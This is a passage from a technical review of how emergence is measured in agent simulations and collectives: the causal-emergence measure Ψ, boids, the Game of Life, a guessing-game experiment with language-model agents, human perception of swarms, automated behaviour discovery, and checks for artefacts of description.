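The current parity determines the next parity, but no single bit gives any information about it. The majority value has a small score because it is weakly related to parity. Three of the four even strings have a majority of 1s and three of the four odd strings have a majority of 0s, so the majority stays the same five times out of eight. The first bit scores zero because the system redraws it independently of its old value. If the rule kept the parity only 90% of the time, parity would score 0.53 bits.

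In this example the score favours parity, so an observer who had started with the majority value would have a good reason to switch. But Rosas and colleagues point out that such systems are not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because the behaviour is simple and there are obvious shortcuts for predicting it. Their criterion concerns how information about the future is spread across the parts, and a system can meet it without being hard to predict.

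The result also depends on the choice of parts. Suppose another observer stores the same state as three different bits: the parity, the first bit and the second bit. No information is lost, because the original third bit can be computed from these three. Parity is now one of the parts and predicts the next parity by itself, so Ψ falls from 1 bit to 0. The paper acknowledges that emergence in its theory is always relative to "a given microscopic partition". In a simulation, the agents defined in the program are a natural choice of parts, but someone studying a brain has to decide whether the parts are neurons, regions or electrodes.

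### Gliders and boids

The first large test used the Game of Life. Rosas and colleagues placed two patterns facing each other on a 15-by-15 grid. Each could be a glider, a "lightweight spaceship" (a larger moving pattern) or nothing. They chose the types and positions at random, ran the game for 1,000 ticks and repeated this 50,000 times. The macro variable was a list of the kinds of pattern on the grid, regardless of position: still patterns, blinking patterns, gliders, spaceships or nothing.

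The kinds of pattern at the start had a mutual information of 0.99 with the kinds at the end. Ψ was 0.58, so the 225 cells, taken individually, accounted for a total of about 0.41. The mutual information between the starting kinds and any single cell at the end was at most 0.009. The paper concludes that gliders and similar patterns may be "causally decoupled" from the cells, meaning that they predict one another without predicting any single cell.

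This result depends heavily on the random positions. If a glider could be anywhere on the grid, one live cell is little evidence that a glider is present. If every run instead began with either a glider or a spaceship in the same fixed place, some cell would be alive for one and dead for the other. That cell alone would identify the starting pattern, so Ψ could not be positive. The score of 0.58 therefore depends on how the runs were set up as well as on the gliders. A single run could not have such a score, because Life is deterministic and a single starting pattern leaves no uncertainty about what follows.

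The second test used ten boids in a square 200 units wide whose opposite edges join. As in Seth's work, the macro variable was the centre of mass. Rosas and colleagues kept the strengths of attraction and alignment fixed, varied how strongly each boid avoided its nearest neighbour, and averaged 25 runs of 5,000 steps at each setting. The boids circled a slowly moving centre when there was no avoidance and scattered when avoidance was strong. At intermediate settings, flocks formed and broke up, and Ψ was positive only in this range.

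The way the researchers prepared the data weakens this result. Like Seth, they described each boid only by its distance from the centre of the environment, and used the change in that distance from step to step. This discards the boid's direction from the centre and its heading. Discarding information about an agent can only lower the information it provides about the future, and so can only raise Ψ. Some of the positive score may therefore come from the discarded data rather than from emergence in the flock.

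### Why a positive score counts and a negative one doesn't

The criterion rests on partial information decomposition, a way of dividing up what several sources reveal about a target. For two agents and a future macro value, there are four pieces:

- **unique** information that only the first agent has;
- **unique** information that only the second has;
- **redundant** information that each of them has separately;
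- **synergistic** information that appears only when an observer looks at both together.

Each agent alone provides its unique information plus the redundant information. Adding the two agents' contributions therefore counts the redundant part twice. If we subtract that sum from what the pair reveals jointly, the unique parts cancel and what remains is:

synergy − redundancy

V cannot provide more information than the full microstate, so Ψ is at most this difference. A positive Ψ therefore guarantees some synergy, which is what the paper means by emergence. If Ψ is negative, there may be little synergy, or plenty of it outweighed by even more redundancy.

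The problem gets worse with more agents. Suppose each agent in the parity example has a second bit that is the same for all three agents and never changes. If V consists of the parity and the shared bit, it carries 2 bits of information about its own future. Each agent alone provides the shared bit, so the sum is 3 bits and Ψ is −1. With ten agents, Ψ would be −8. The criterion no longer detects the parity, even though the parity behaves as before.

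This is probably why the circling boids failed. Their centre of mass was easy to predict, but the boids moved so similarly that their separate contributions added up to more than the whole.

In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) add the redundant information back. In its simplest form, their correction estimates the information that all N agents share and adds it N − 1 times. In the example with the shared bit, this adds 2 bits for three agents or 9 bits for ten, and Ψ returns to 1. They reran the boid simulations 20 times per setting and analysed recordings of six groups of ten ayu, a Japanese fish.

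| Group | Original Ψ | Corrected Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Boids, no avoidance (circling) | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Boids, avoidance 0.1 (flocking) | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Boids, avoidance 0.2 (nearly random) | 0.34 | almost unchanged |
| Fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The correction changes the conclusion about the circling boids and the fish. A fuller version, which also handles information shared by smaller groups, changes the ranking too, so that the circling boids score higher than the flocking ones. The corrected measure falls steadily as the group becomes less cohesive, whereas in 2020 the measure had seemed to confirm the intuition that emergence peaks between order and disorder.

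Sas and colleagues expected a positive score because the fish were visibly schooling, and they attributed the original near-zero score to a fault in the estimator. They may well be right, but they were testing the measure against people's visual judgement of what counts as collective behaviour, so it cannot also serve as an independent check on that judgement.

### Coins on a table

Ψ can also be positive when the parts have no influence on each other. Suppose someone puts two coins on a table without looking at them and leaves them alone, and let V be whether they match. V never changes, so its present value gives 1 bit of information about its future value. Neither coin alone gives any information about whether they match. Ψ is therefore 1 bit, the same as for the parity rule.

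The number of heads, a more ordinary summary, scores 0.5 bits. Its current value provides 1.5 bits of information about its future value, and each coin alone provides 0.5 bits of that information.

Averages of moving agents behave the same way. Suppose ten agents move independently along a line, and each one's velocity has a correlation of 0.7 with its velocity one step earlier. If the velocities follow a normal distribution, their average has a Ψ of about 0.12 bits. This may help explain why the nearly random boids scored above zero.

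The correction for redundancy does not fix this. Sas and colleagues estimate what the agents share by taking the smallest amount of information that any one agent reveals. This treats ten unrelated agents that each reveal a little about the average as if they all revealed the same thing, and the correction raises their score from 0.12 to 0.45 bits. Other definitions of redundancy would give other answers, so the corrected criterion requires a choice of definition that the original did not.

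None of this contradicts the theorem that a positive Ψ implies synergy. Predicting whether two coins will match requires both coins. But a reader who takes "emergent" to mean that the agents are interacting would be misled. To support a claim of interaction, an observer has to compare the score with the score similar agents would produce if they ignored one another.

### Letting a program choose the variable

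Rosas and colleagues also prove that a system has some causally emergent variable exactly when its parts have synergy about their joint future. An observer can therefore test a system's capacity for emergence without proposing a macro variable. The observer still has to choose the parts and the time step, and the calculation quickly becomes too large as the number of parts grows. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, put the limit for a full decomposition at about five variables. Researchers usually calculate synergy for pairs of agents instead, and so miss any synergy that requires three or more.

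*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) applies a related measure to agents trained by reinforcement learning. The measure adds up two kinds of predictive information that belong to the whole, one about the future of single components and the other about the future of the whole. This measure too can be calculated without choosing a macro variable, but a positive result does not identify which variable the observer should look at.

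Another approach is to learn the variable from data. Christos Kaplanis, Pedro Mediano and Fernando Rosas proposed this in *Learning causally emergent representations*, and David McSharry and colleagues followed it with a method for learning several different variables. As Riedl and Rosas explain, Ψ can serve as a training objective. A neural network computes V from the microstate, and training adjusts the network to maximize Ψ. In the parity example, a network that succeeded would find parity without anyone having suggested it.

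Training a network to find the emergent variable removes the observer's most visible choice but leaves the others. Trained on recordings of two untouched coins, the same network would identify whether the coins match as an excellent emergent variable. A high score is also weaker evidence when a program has searched for it, just as a large group of birds is weaker evidence of flocking when someone has shifted the bins to make the group as large as possible.

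*Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) learns a macro variable with a different objective, the effective information described earlier, and applies the method to boids and to Life. The network must also reconstruct the microstate approximately from its macro prediction, which discourages it from finding variables that predict themselves but carry no information about the agents. However, the researchers set the number of macro dimensions before training, even though part of what an observer would like to find out is whether a flock has one important variable or four.

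In large systems, redundancy often makes Ψ negative whatever the variable. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) still uses Ψ to compare a learned variable at different stages of training, treating a less negative score as a sign of more emergence. The boids results are a reason for caution, because the flocking group scored far higher than the circling group before correction but lower after full correction. A rising Ψ can simply mean that the parts have become less alike.

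### Do language-model agents coordinate?

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied these methods to groups of agents that each run on a large language model. In his experiment, ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent receives only the feedback that the total was too high or too low. The agents cannot communicate, and they are not given one another's guesses or the size of the group.

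The task is hard for agents that all do the same thing. If the target is 203 and all ten agents guess 20, the total of 200 is too low. If they all guess 21, the total of 210 is too high. Identical agents can alternate like this forever, and the group succeeds only if some members behave differently from the rest.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions:

- **Plain:** the agents get the rules and the advice to keep guessing the middle of the remaining range.
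- **Persona:** each agent also gets an invented identity, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music.
- **Theory of mind:** each agent gets a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

In Riedl's analysis, the microstate is how far each agent's guess lies above or below an equal share of the target. The macro variable is the group's error, the total minus the target. Riedl sorted the values into two bins, high and low, and predicted one round ahead. He used three measures: Ψ, the synergy between pairs of agents, and how much three agents jointly reveal about the next group error.

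Short recordings tend to inflate information measures, so Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data. One kind of shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which destroys any stable roles. Another rearranges blocks of rounds and, according to the appendix, moves all the agents' guesses together. If so, it also destroys each agent's own habits over time, and ten agents that ignored one another could score higher than the shuffled data just because their habits persisted. Riedl therefore also removed steady trends from the data and, in a stricter comparison, subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that always guess the middle of the remaining range.

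Only 3.5% of the 600 groups differed in Ψ from their shuffled versions at the usual 5% level, fewer than chance alone would produce. The evidence comes from pooling the groups, which gave a combined p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. The corrected scores were above zero in all three conditions, with a median of 0.07 after Riedl removed the trends. The result was clearest for the plain groups (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) and weakest for the theory-of-mind groups (p = 0.02).

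The three-agent measure gave nearly the opposite result. It was indistinguishable from zero in the plain and persona conditions and clearly positive with the theory-of-mind prompt (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Riedl describes the plain groups as having synergy over time but little alignment, and concludes that the prompt turns a collection of agents into an integrated group. However, observing three agents revealed no more than observing the best pair among them, so the prompt mostly added agreement rather than a more complex division of labour. An observer who relied on Ψ alone would have picked out the groups that Riedl considers uncoordinated.

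The choice of comparison also matters. These are the p-values for synergy between pairs when Riedl used three bins instead of two:

| What Riedl removed from the data | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trends | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.99 |
| The behaviour of simple guessing programs | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.025 |

Every condition except theory of mind shows synergy under the first comparison, while only theory of mind does under the second. Riedl prefers the second because it excludes whatever agents would do by following the feedback independently, and he attributes the 0.99 to sparse data. His preference is reasonable, since the coin example requires this comparison. But 0.025 is modest evidence with three conditions tested, and it would not pass the usual correction for multiple tests.

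The link to performance is weaker still. The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often the groups hit the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, although groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). A test of whether the theory-of-mind prompt helped by raising synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups per condition. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, succeeded at most 14% of the time and usually stayed stuck between too high and too low. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded between 51% and 75% of the time. All four models showed synergy between pairs in the pooled test. The pooled test of Ψ was positive for Llama 70B and Qwen3 but not for Llama 8B or Gemini, although a different test of the same Gemini scores was positive in two of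 three conditions. Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles about what the others were doing, so Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

These results come from a single task and from models now well behind the best available. Riedl acknowledges the first limit and adds that measures based on pairs will miss synergy among larger groups. Riedl and Rosas use the experiment to support a general rule that researchers should call an AI system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the task. They acknowledge that their theory leaves researchers to decide what to treat as the parts, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look and how to measure redundancy. They recommend justifying each decision and checking whether the results hold under alternatives. Riedl did much of this, and the table above shows why it was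 necessary.

Nobody appears to have independently replicated Riedl's guessing-game experiment. Related work measures coordination in other ways. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) uses the archive of MoltBook, a large population of language-model agents, and tests how much effort coordination takes. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) covers nine models and repeats an earlier study by its first author. For the repeat, a second researcher rebuilt the simulated environment from a written protocol, ran the agents in it and kept control of the locked analysis plans. A similar rebuild of Riedl's game, with the bins and the comparison fixed in advance, would show whether the theory-of-mind result replicates.

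## What do human and automated observers detect?

Reynolds and, much later, Sas and colleagues judged partly by eye whether a group was moving collectively. Other researchers have tested how well people recognise collective motion and have built programs that search simulations for it.

### People watching swarms

*Assessing Human Judgment of Computationally Generated Swarming Behavior* (2018) showed 30 people 144 runs of a two-dimensional boids program. Each run had 100 particles, drawn as dots that didn't show which way they were heading. The runs differed in the particles' top speed and in the strengths of attraction, repulsion and alignment, any of which could be zero. For each run, people answered whether the dots were swarming, whether they were grouped and whether they were moving in an ordered way.

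The participants never all agreed about swarming. The share who saw it ranged from about 5% to about 90% across runs. A majority saw swarming in all 90 runs that used attraction alone, attraction with repulsion, or all three forces, so alignment was not necessary. Within these runs, faster particles looked more like a swarm on average, but one participant saw less swarming as the speed increased.

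Some of the disagreement may come from the question, which asked about motion like that of "birds or bees or flies or insects". Geese in formation and flies over a pond move very differently. The study defines a swarm as a group whose members move in diverse directions, so a perfectly parallel flock would not qualify, even though its polarisation would be high.

These results are a reason to test claims that every observer would recognize a behavior. *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025) describes an automatic milling detector with thresholds set so that "any observer would recognize the behavior as milling". People may agree more about milling than about swarming, but finding out would require a test with observers.

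Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, measured how much random motion can surround a pattern before people fail to detect it. Seventy-two people recruited online each watched 24 videos of 2,048 simulated robots. In 18 of the videos, some robots gathered together, flocked or dispersed while the rest moved at random, with six videos for each behaviour. In the other six, all the robots moved at random. The first video of each behaviour had 50% of the robots moving at random. Walker raised this percentage halfway to 100% for the next video of that behaviour after a correct answer, and lowered it halfway to 50% after a wrong one.

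The highest noise level at which people answered correctly averaged 85%, which leaves about 300 robots performing the behaviour. Gathering was the easiest behaviour to recognise, as *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) also reports. People who watched longer recognised flocking at higher noise levels, probably because a flock needs time to settle on a direction. Several participants said they had deliberately unfocused their eyes.

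People also identified pure noise correctly less often than any of the three behaviours, so they sometimes saw patterns that weren't there. This weakens the 85% figure, because one lucky guess can raise a person's score. Suppose someone recognises flocking at noise levels up to 80% and picks one of the three behaviours at random above that. Their score would be 75% without lucky guesses, but guessing gives them a 56% chance of scoring at least 84% over six videos.

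In a second experiment, Walker asked 26 people to draw where a swarm of 256 robots would be at the end of a 30-second trial. One display showed every robot's position and heading, which takes 768 numbers. Another used only 34 numbers to show the swarm's midpoint and two ellipses, one around the whole swarm and one around its middle half. Walker scored each drawing by the area it shared with the swarm's final shape, divided by the total area the two covered. The average score was 50.5% with the full display and 51.2% with the ellipses, which is not a significant difference. Most participants still preferred the full display.

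The summary people form by eye can also differ from one a program computes. *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* reports that the direction in which a swarm seems to be heading biases people's judgements of where its centre is. The centre of mass that Seth and Rosas used as a macro variable does not have this bias.

Seiffert, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *Motion perception of biological swarms*, studied what makes a swarm recognisable. They turned recordings of 256 schooling fish into moving dots. Sixteen students memorised a clip and then tried to pick it out from a pair, with randomly moving dots replacing some of the fish. In half the blocks, the researchers scrambled the clips by shifting each dot to a different place while keeping its path and speed. The students chose correctly 89% of the time with the original clips and 81% with the scrambled ones.

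Shifting the dots does not change their velocities, so a clip and its scrambled version have the same polarisation at every moment. Whatever made the originals easier to recognise must therefore depend on the dots' positions, which polarisation does not measure.

Seiffert and colleagues then asked four experienced observers, two of them involved in the research, to judge the direction of different moving patterns. The observers could still do this at 94% noise for a rigid rotating square, 88% for the fish and 86% for unstructured dots moving in a spiral. The researchers concluded that people probably see swarms through their general ability to detect large-scale motion rather than a specialised mechanism like the one for recognising a walking person. This conclusion is tentative because the study had only four observers.

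Audiences may also see different things when behaviours share a name. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026) compares the same set of collective behaviours on three robot swarms. The appearance of one behaviour ranged from a slowly drifting lattice to a constantly moving cloud.

### Searching for behaviours nobody has specified

A program can examine many more runs than a person can, but someone has to specify what makes two runs different. In novelty search, a program evolves controllers by rewarding those whose behaviour differs from anything found so far. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) introduced the method to swarm robotics to solve set tasks. It found that much of the search was wasted when the quantities describing a run had little to do with the task.

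Brown, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities*, removed the task. They wanted to know everything that a swarm can do when each robot has a single sensor, which detects only whether another robot is straight ahead. Four numbers determine how a robot sets its two wheel speeds in response. The search works as follows:

1. The program generates 100 random controllers.
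2. It simulates each one with 30 robots in a walled arena and reduces the run to five descriptors, averaged over the last 100 steps.
3. It calculates each controller's novelty from the distances between its descriptors and those of earlier runs.
4. It stores every controller in an archive, then combines and mutates the most novel ones to produce the next 100.
5. After 100 generations, it compresses the descriptors to two dimensions and sorts the runs into clusters.
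6. A person watches a representative run from each cluster and names the behaviour.

The five descriptors are:

- **average speed**;
- **scatter**, the average squared distance from the group's centre;
- **radial variance**, how much the distances from the centre vary;
- **angular momentum** about the centre;
- **group rotation**, which is like angular momentum but gives robots far from the centre no extra weight.

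If b is the list of five values for a new run and b₁ to b₁₅ are the 15 most similar lists found so far, then:

novelty(b) = [distance(b, b₁) + … + distance(b, b₁₅)] / 15

Brown and colleagues identified five collective behaviours in an archive of 8,020 runs. Earlier researchers had already found two of them, in which the robots form a neat revolving circle or gather in a cluster. Nobody had shown that such simple robots could produce the other three, which were dispersing, sliding along the walls, and milling around without forming a perfect circle. In a sixth group of runs, the robots circled individually with no collective pattern.

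The result depended partly on how the program sorted the archive. One clustering method identified milling as a separate behaviour, while another, applied to the same runs, missed it and returned more variations of the revolving circle. Brown and colleagues accept that emergent behaviours will always be, in some sense, "relative to the eye of the beholder".

The five descriptors also limit which behaviours the search counts as new, and none of them measures alignment. Suppose a compact group of robots all drive east at the same speed. Their angular momentum about the centre is zero and their group rotation is close to zero. If the robots instead jitter in random directions at that speed, with the same spacing, all five descriptors stay nearly the same. Once the search had found the jittering group, a flock with a polarisation of 1 would get a very low novelty score. These robots may not be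 able to flock, but the search is a weak test of whether they can.

### Learning what counts as different

In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023), Mattson and Brown replaced the five formulas with a neural network that learns partly from people. The network converts an image of the robots' paths into five numbers. People label example runs, and the program groups the runs in threes, two with the same label and one with a different label. Training adjusts the network so that the matching runs' numbers are closer to each other than to the third run's. The search can then use distinctions that nobody has written as a formula, but those distinctions depend on who labelled the runs.

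Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023), in *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, compared several kinds of descriptor on swarms that mixed two types of robot. They either ran a novelty search or sampled 5,000 controllers at random, then sorted the runs into 20 clusters and counted the distinct behaviours. The table gives the range of averages across clustering methods and ways of treating the two robot types.

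| Descriptors | Novelty search | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formulas | 7.7–8.7 | 5.7–7.3 |
| Network trained on swarms and human labels | 6.7–8.0 | 6.3–8.0 |
| ResNet18, a general image-recognition network | 4.0–5.7 | 7.0–8.7 |

ResNet18 worked well for sorting random samples but badly for guiding a search. A likely reason is that the search selected for image differences that people would not count as different behaviours. The learned descriptors did no better than the formulas here, but the network had been trained only on swarms of identical robots.

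Mattson and colleagues' best method regularly showed a person the most novel runs so far, and it found 91% more behaviours than the fully automated search. However, a person also decided which behaviours were interesting and distinct enough to count, so the test favours a method that uses human judgement during the search.

Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning and Real2Sim2Real Transfer*, trained a network without human labels on three frames from each of 6,000 simulated videos. For each video, the program made two altered copies by cropping, rotating and sometimes mirroring the frames. The network learned to give the two copies similar descriptors and to separate these from the descriptors of other videos.

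The researchers ran three searches with each kind of descriptor, and each search returned ten controllers. The searches using Brown's formulas never found dispersal, while those using the new network found it twice per search on average. In tests on labelled videos, the formulas placed dispersal close to runs with no collective behaviour more often than the network did, which may explain the difference.

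The researchers still decided which differences the network should ignore. They treated a video and its mirror image as the same, so the network learns to ignore whether a group turns clockwise or anticlockwise. Brown's angular momentum distinguishes the two directions because it has opposite signs for them.

The 2025 study also tested the behaviours on real robots. Milling and wall-following appeared only in a simulator that let robots slide past walls and one another without friction, and neither worked on the real robots. Brown and colleagues had found both in a frictionless arena. The simulated robots did mill, so the observer had read those runs correctly, but the simulator's rules were unrealistic for these machines.

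### Scoring simulations with a vision-language model

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, used an observer that had not been built for swarms at all. Their method, ASAL, renders the state of a simulation as an image and passes it to CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the internet. CLIP converts an image or a phrase into a list of numbers called an embedding, and images have similar embeddings to phrases that describe them. ASAL uses these similarities for three kinds of search:

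- **Target:** find a simulation whose image matches a phrase such as "a caterpillar".
- **Open-endedness:** find a simulation that keeps producing images unlike its own earlier ones.
- **Illumination:** find a set of simulations whose images are as different from one another as possible.

For open-endedness, the program compares each snapshot with the most similar earlier one and averages the results:

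score = average over t of the largest similarity(image at t, image at an earlier time)

A low score is better. If a pattern freezes, each new snapshot is identical to an earlier one, so the similarities are as high as possible.

Kumar and colleagues tried ASAL on several kinds of simulation. In their version of boids, a neural network rather than Reynolds's rules steered each of 128 boids according to its 16 nearest neighbours, and ASAL varied the network. The illumination search found flocking, snaking and circling without anyone describing them first. It also found cell-like forms in Lenia, a version of Life with continuous space and time. In Particle Life, where several types of particle attract or repel one another, ASAL could produce "a caterpillar" only with at least 1,000 particles.

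The open-endedness search covered all 262,144 automata that, like Conway's Game of Life, update a cell according to its own state and its number of live neighbours. Life ranked in the top 5%. This suggests that the open-endedness score captures something people find interesting, but up to about 13,000 other automata could rank above Life.

Kumar and colleagues write that this method "outsources the subjectivity" of open-endedness to the model's representation, which "embodies the observer". They repeated the illumination searches with DINOv2, a model trained only on images, and with raw pixels to see how much the representation mattered. They judged CLIP slightly better than DINOv2 at producing variety that people would recognise, and both much better than pixels.

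A pixel-based search can score endless noise as endless novelty, because two screens of random flicker differ in about half their cells. A person would see the same static each time, and CLIP probably also rates the two screens as similar. In one comparison, the automaton chosen using pixels settled into one region of CLIP's embedding space, while the one chosen using CLIP kept moving. But that comparison favours CLIP because it uses CLIP's own measure of change.

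Kumar and colleagues conclude that the choice of model doesn't seem to matter much, but they compared only two models, by eye, on two kinds of simulation. The poor results with ResNet18 are a reason for caution, although that network is older and guided a different search. CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models may detect different things.

ASAL also scores still images, which can hide motion. A single picture of our six circling agents, drawn as dots, could equally show six agents standing still. Kumar and colleagues suggest using video models, which could distinguish the two cases.

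### When the detector is part of the simulation

None of these observers affects the run it is watching. In EB-DEVS, a framework for writing simulations, the program can detect a group-level property during the run and report it to the agents. Foguelman, Ferreyra and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation of Emergence in Artificial Societies*, explain how to use it. EB-DEVS extends an older framework, DEVS, in which parts of a simulation change state when particular events occur. DEVS can group parts inside a container, but the container has no state or behaviour of its own. EB-DEVS adds both:

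1. When an agent changes state, it can send a message up to its container.
2. The container uses the message, its own state and the time since its last change to compute a new group-level state.
3. A second function makes some or all of that state available to the agents.
4. The agents can use this information the next time they update.

The group-level property could be an index of how happy the residents are in Schelling's segregation model, or the Gini index of inequality in a model of agents gathering sugar. In an epidemic model, the property can be used to impose quarantines.

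If the agents ignore the reports, detecting a property during the run gives the same information as calculating it afterwards. If they respond, the choice of detector changes what happens. Suppose our six circling agents also follow a rule to head north permanently if they ever receive a report of disorder. A detector that uses polarisation gets 0 and reports disorder, so the agents leave the circle and fly north. A detector that uses rotation gets 1, and the agents keep circling.

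In the earlier notation, the observer's function f has become part of the microdynamic F. Researchers who choose different detectors are therefore running different simulations, not describing the same one differently. Foguelman and colleagues associate this kind of feedback with strong emergence, though not in Bedau's sense.

An outside observer can still use a different description from the agents. When the six agents turn north, their polarisation rises from 0 to 1 and their rotation falls from 1 to 0. Someone measuring only rotation would report that order had disappeared at the moment the agents' own detector began to detect it.

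## How can an artefact of description be recognised?

A researcher who reports a pattern in a simulation, or reports that there is none, can be wrong in three ways:

- **Invented pattern:** the description produces a regularity that is not in the agents' behaviour.
- **Missed pattern:** the agents' behaviour has a regularity that the chosen variables do not register.
- **Miscredited pattern:** the regularity is real, but the researcher attributes it to interaction between the agents when something else causes it.

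To expose any of these mistakes, the researcher has to change the description, the recorded histories, the rules of the simulation or the random numbers, because repeating the same measurement on the same run will not reveal them. Each change catches some mistakes but not others.

### A flock in a shared wind

Suppose 100 agents fly in two dimensions at an airspeed of 1. They follow the Vicsek model's alignment rule, but with random turns of up to 180 degrees either way, which cancel the rule's effect. A wind of speed 2 carries all the agents along, and its direction rotates steadily, completing a circle every 360 ticks.

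The observer records the agents' velocity over the ground, which is the sum of their own velocity through the air and the wind's. Since the wind is twice as fast as the agents, they all move within 30 degrees of the wind's direction. Their polarisation is 0.93 over the ground but 0.09 relative to the air, which is the chance level for 100 agents. A researcher who measured 0.93 and then found an alignment rule in the program would naturally, but wrongly, attribute the polarisation to that rule.

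### Changing the bins, thresholds and time windows

Suppose the researcher also sorts the agents' headings over the ground into four 90-degree bins and counts the agents in the fullest bin. The fixed bins create a cycle, as they did with the eight turning birds earlier. Every 90 ticks, the wind's direction crosses a border between bins, and the count falls from 100 to about 50 and then returns to 100.

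Moving the bin borders by 45 degrees shifts the peaks but leaves the 90-tick cycle in place. Making the bins 60 degrees wide, however, changes the cycle to 60 ticks. A cycle whose length follows the width of the bins comes from the description. If the researcher instead measures headings from the flock's average heading and uses a bin from −45 to 45 degrees, the count is 100 at every tick.

The choice of time window can also change the result. If the researcher uses each agent's total movement over 90 ticks, the random turns largely cancel out and polarisation rises above 0.99. Over 360 ticks, the wind cancels out instead, and polarisation falls to 0.09. The alignment is real, but a researcher who used only the longest window would miss it. A result that changes with the settings may therefore belong to a real pattern with a particular scale rather than be an artefact, and the researcher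 should report the range of settings over which it appears.

Barra and Ladiana (2026), in *Memory in biological Lévy walks from the dynamic-entropy formalism*, ran this kind of check on GPS tracks of 26 wild baboons. They estimated how strongly a baboon's heading follows the earlier headings of its three nearest neighbours. The estimate barely changed with the time step, from 0.449 at 10 seconds to 0.447 at 30 seconds. For homing pigeons they used one-second steps, which are too long to show who leads, because pigeons follow their leaders within a fraction of a second.

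Passing this test does not show what causes a pattern. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 would classify the flock in the wind as polarised, but none would show that the wind is the cause.

### Using variables of different kinds

Midge swarms have a pattern that the usual variables miss. Midges hover over a landmark such as a puddle, and each insect seems to fly independently. For *Collective behaviour without collective order in wild swarms of midges* (2013), Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues filmed swarms of 100 to 600 midges in the parks of Rome and reconstructed their paths in three dimensions. Polarisation averaged only 0.21, compared with about 0.97 in starling flocks. Measures of rotation and expansion were also low.

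The researchers then subtracted the swarm's overall motion from each midge's velocity and compared what remained for pairs of midges at different distances. Midges up to about 19 centimetres apart tended to deviate from the overall motion in similar ways, although nearest neighbours were only about 5 centimetres apart. The total correlation was up to 100 times higher than in a simulation of midges that ignored one another.

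The flock in the wind gives the opposite results. Its polarisation is high, but after we subtract the average velocity, only the random headings remain and the correlation is close to zero. An observer who measures both polarisation and correlation can see that the midges and the flock differ in more than how ordered they are.

Polarisation was still somewhat informative about the midges. Random headings in three dimensions would give an average polarisation of about 0.09 for 100 midges and 0.04 for 600, so 0.21 is low but well above chance. Attanasi and colleagues also saw brief bursts of much higher order, which they took as a first hint of correlation.

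Adding variables can reveal a pattern that earlier ones missed, but it can never show that there is no pattern left to find.

### Shuffling the agents' histories

A researcher who has only a recording can still estimate what it would look like if the agents had not responded to one another, for example by shifting each agent's history in time by a different random amount. Each agent keeps its own habits, but its movements no longer coincide with those of the others.

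A result that persists when the data are time-shifted is not evidence of interaction. Barra and Ladiana tested this on immune cells in zebrafish. An analysis of the cells' average speed suggested that the group's past influenced its present for eight time steps, the longest delay they tried. They got the same result from all 20 time-shifted versions of the data, so the apparent influence came only from each cell's speed depending on its own earlier speed.

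In the same test, the estimate of the baboons' alignment fell from 0.449 to 0.10. Barra and Ladiana attribute the remainder to geography, because baboons that pass the same place at different times tend to head the same way.

Time-shifting removes the effects of a shared, changing wind as well as those of interaction, so a pattern that disappears under the test did not necessarily come from interaction. In the windy flock, it lowers polarisation from 0.93 to 0.09 because the shifted histories combine moments when the wind blew in different directions. If the wind had blown steadily in one direction, polarisation would have stayed at 0.93.

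The shuffle also has to disturb something that the variable measures. Swapping the agents' identities at each tick breaks up their individual histories but leaves polarisation unchanged, because polarisation does not depend on which agent has which heading.

### Switching off the interactions

In a simulation, the researcher can remove the alignment rule and run the program again with the same wind. The table compares the flock in the wind with an invented flock in still air. Members of the invented flock copy their neighbours closely enough to reach the same polarisation, while the whole flock slowly turns in a circle.

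| Polarisation over the ground | Flock in the wind | Flock that copies neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| After time-shifting each agent | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| With interactions switched off | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| With any wind switched off | 0.09 | 0.93 |

The flocks differ only in the last two rows. The second flock takes time to reach 0.09 because its agents start out aligned and gradually lose their common heading. A researcher who stopped the run too early would wrongly conclude that interactions made no difference.

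If polarisation stays high when interactions are removed, they were not necessary for it, but the agents may still have been interacting, for example by copying one another in a wind that would have aligned them anyway. If polarisation falls, interactions were necessary under those conditions, but perhaps not sufficient. Removing interactions can also scatter the agents, which exposes them to different winds if the wind varies from place to place.

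The rest of the environment has to stay the same in the comparison. In the midge study, the simulation that Attanasi and colleagues used for comparison kept the attraction to a landmark but left out gusts, sounds and changes of light, so it ruled out the landmark as the only cause of the correlations, but not the landmark combined with outside disturbances.

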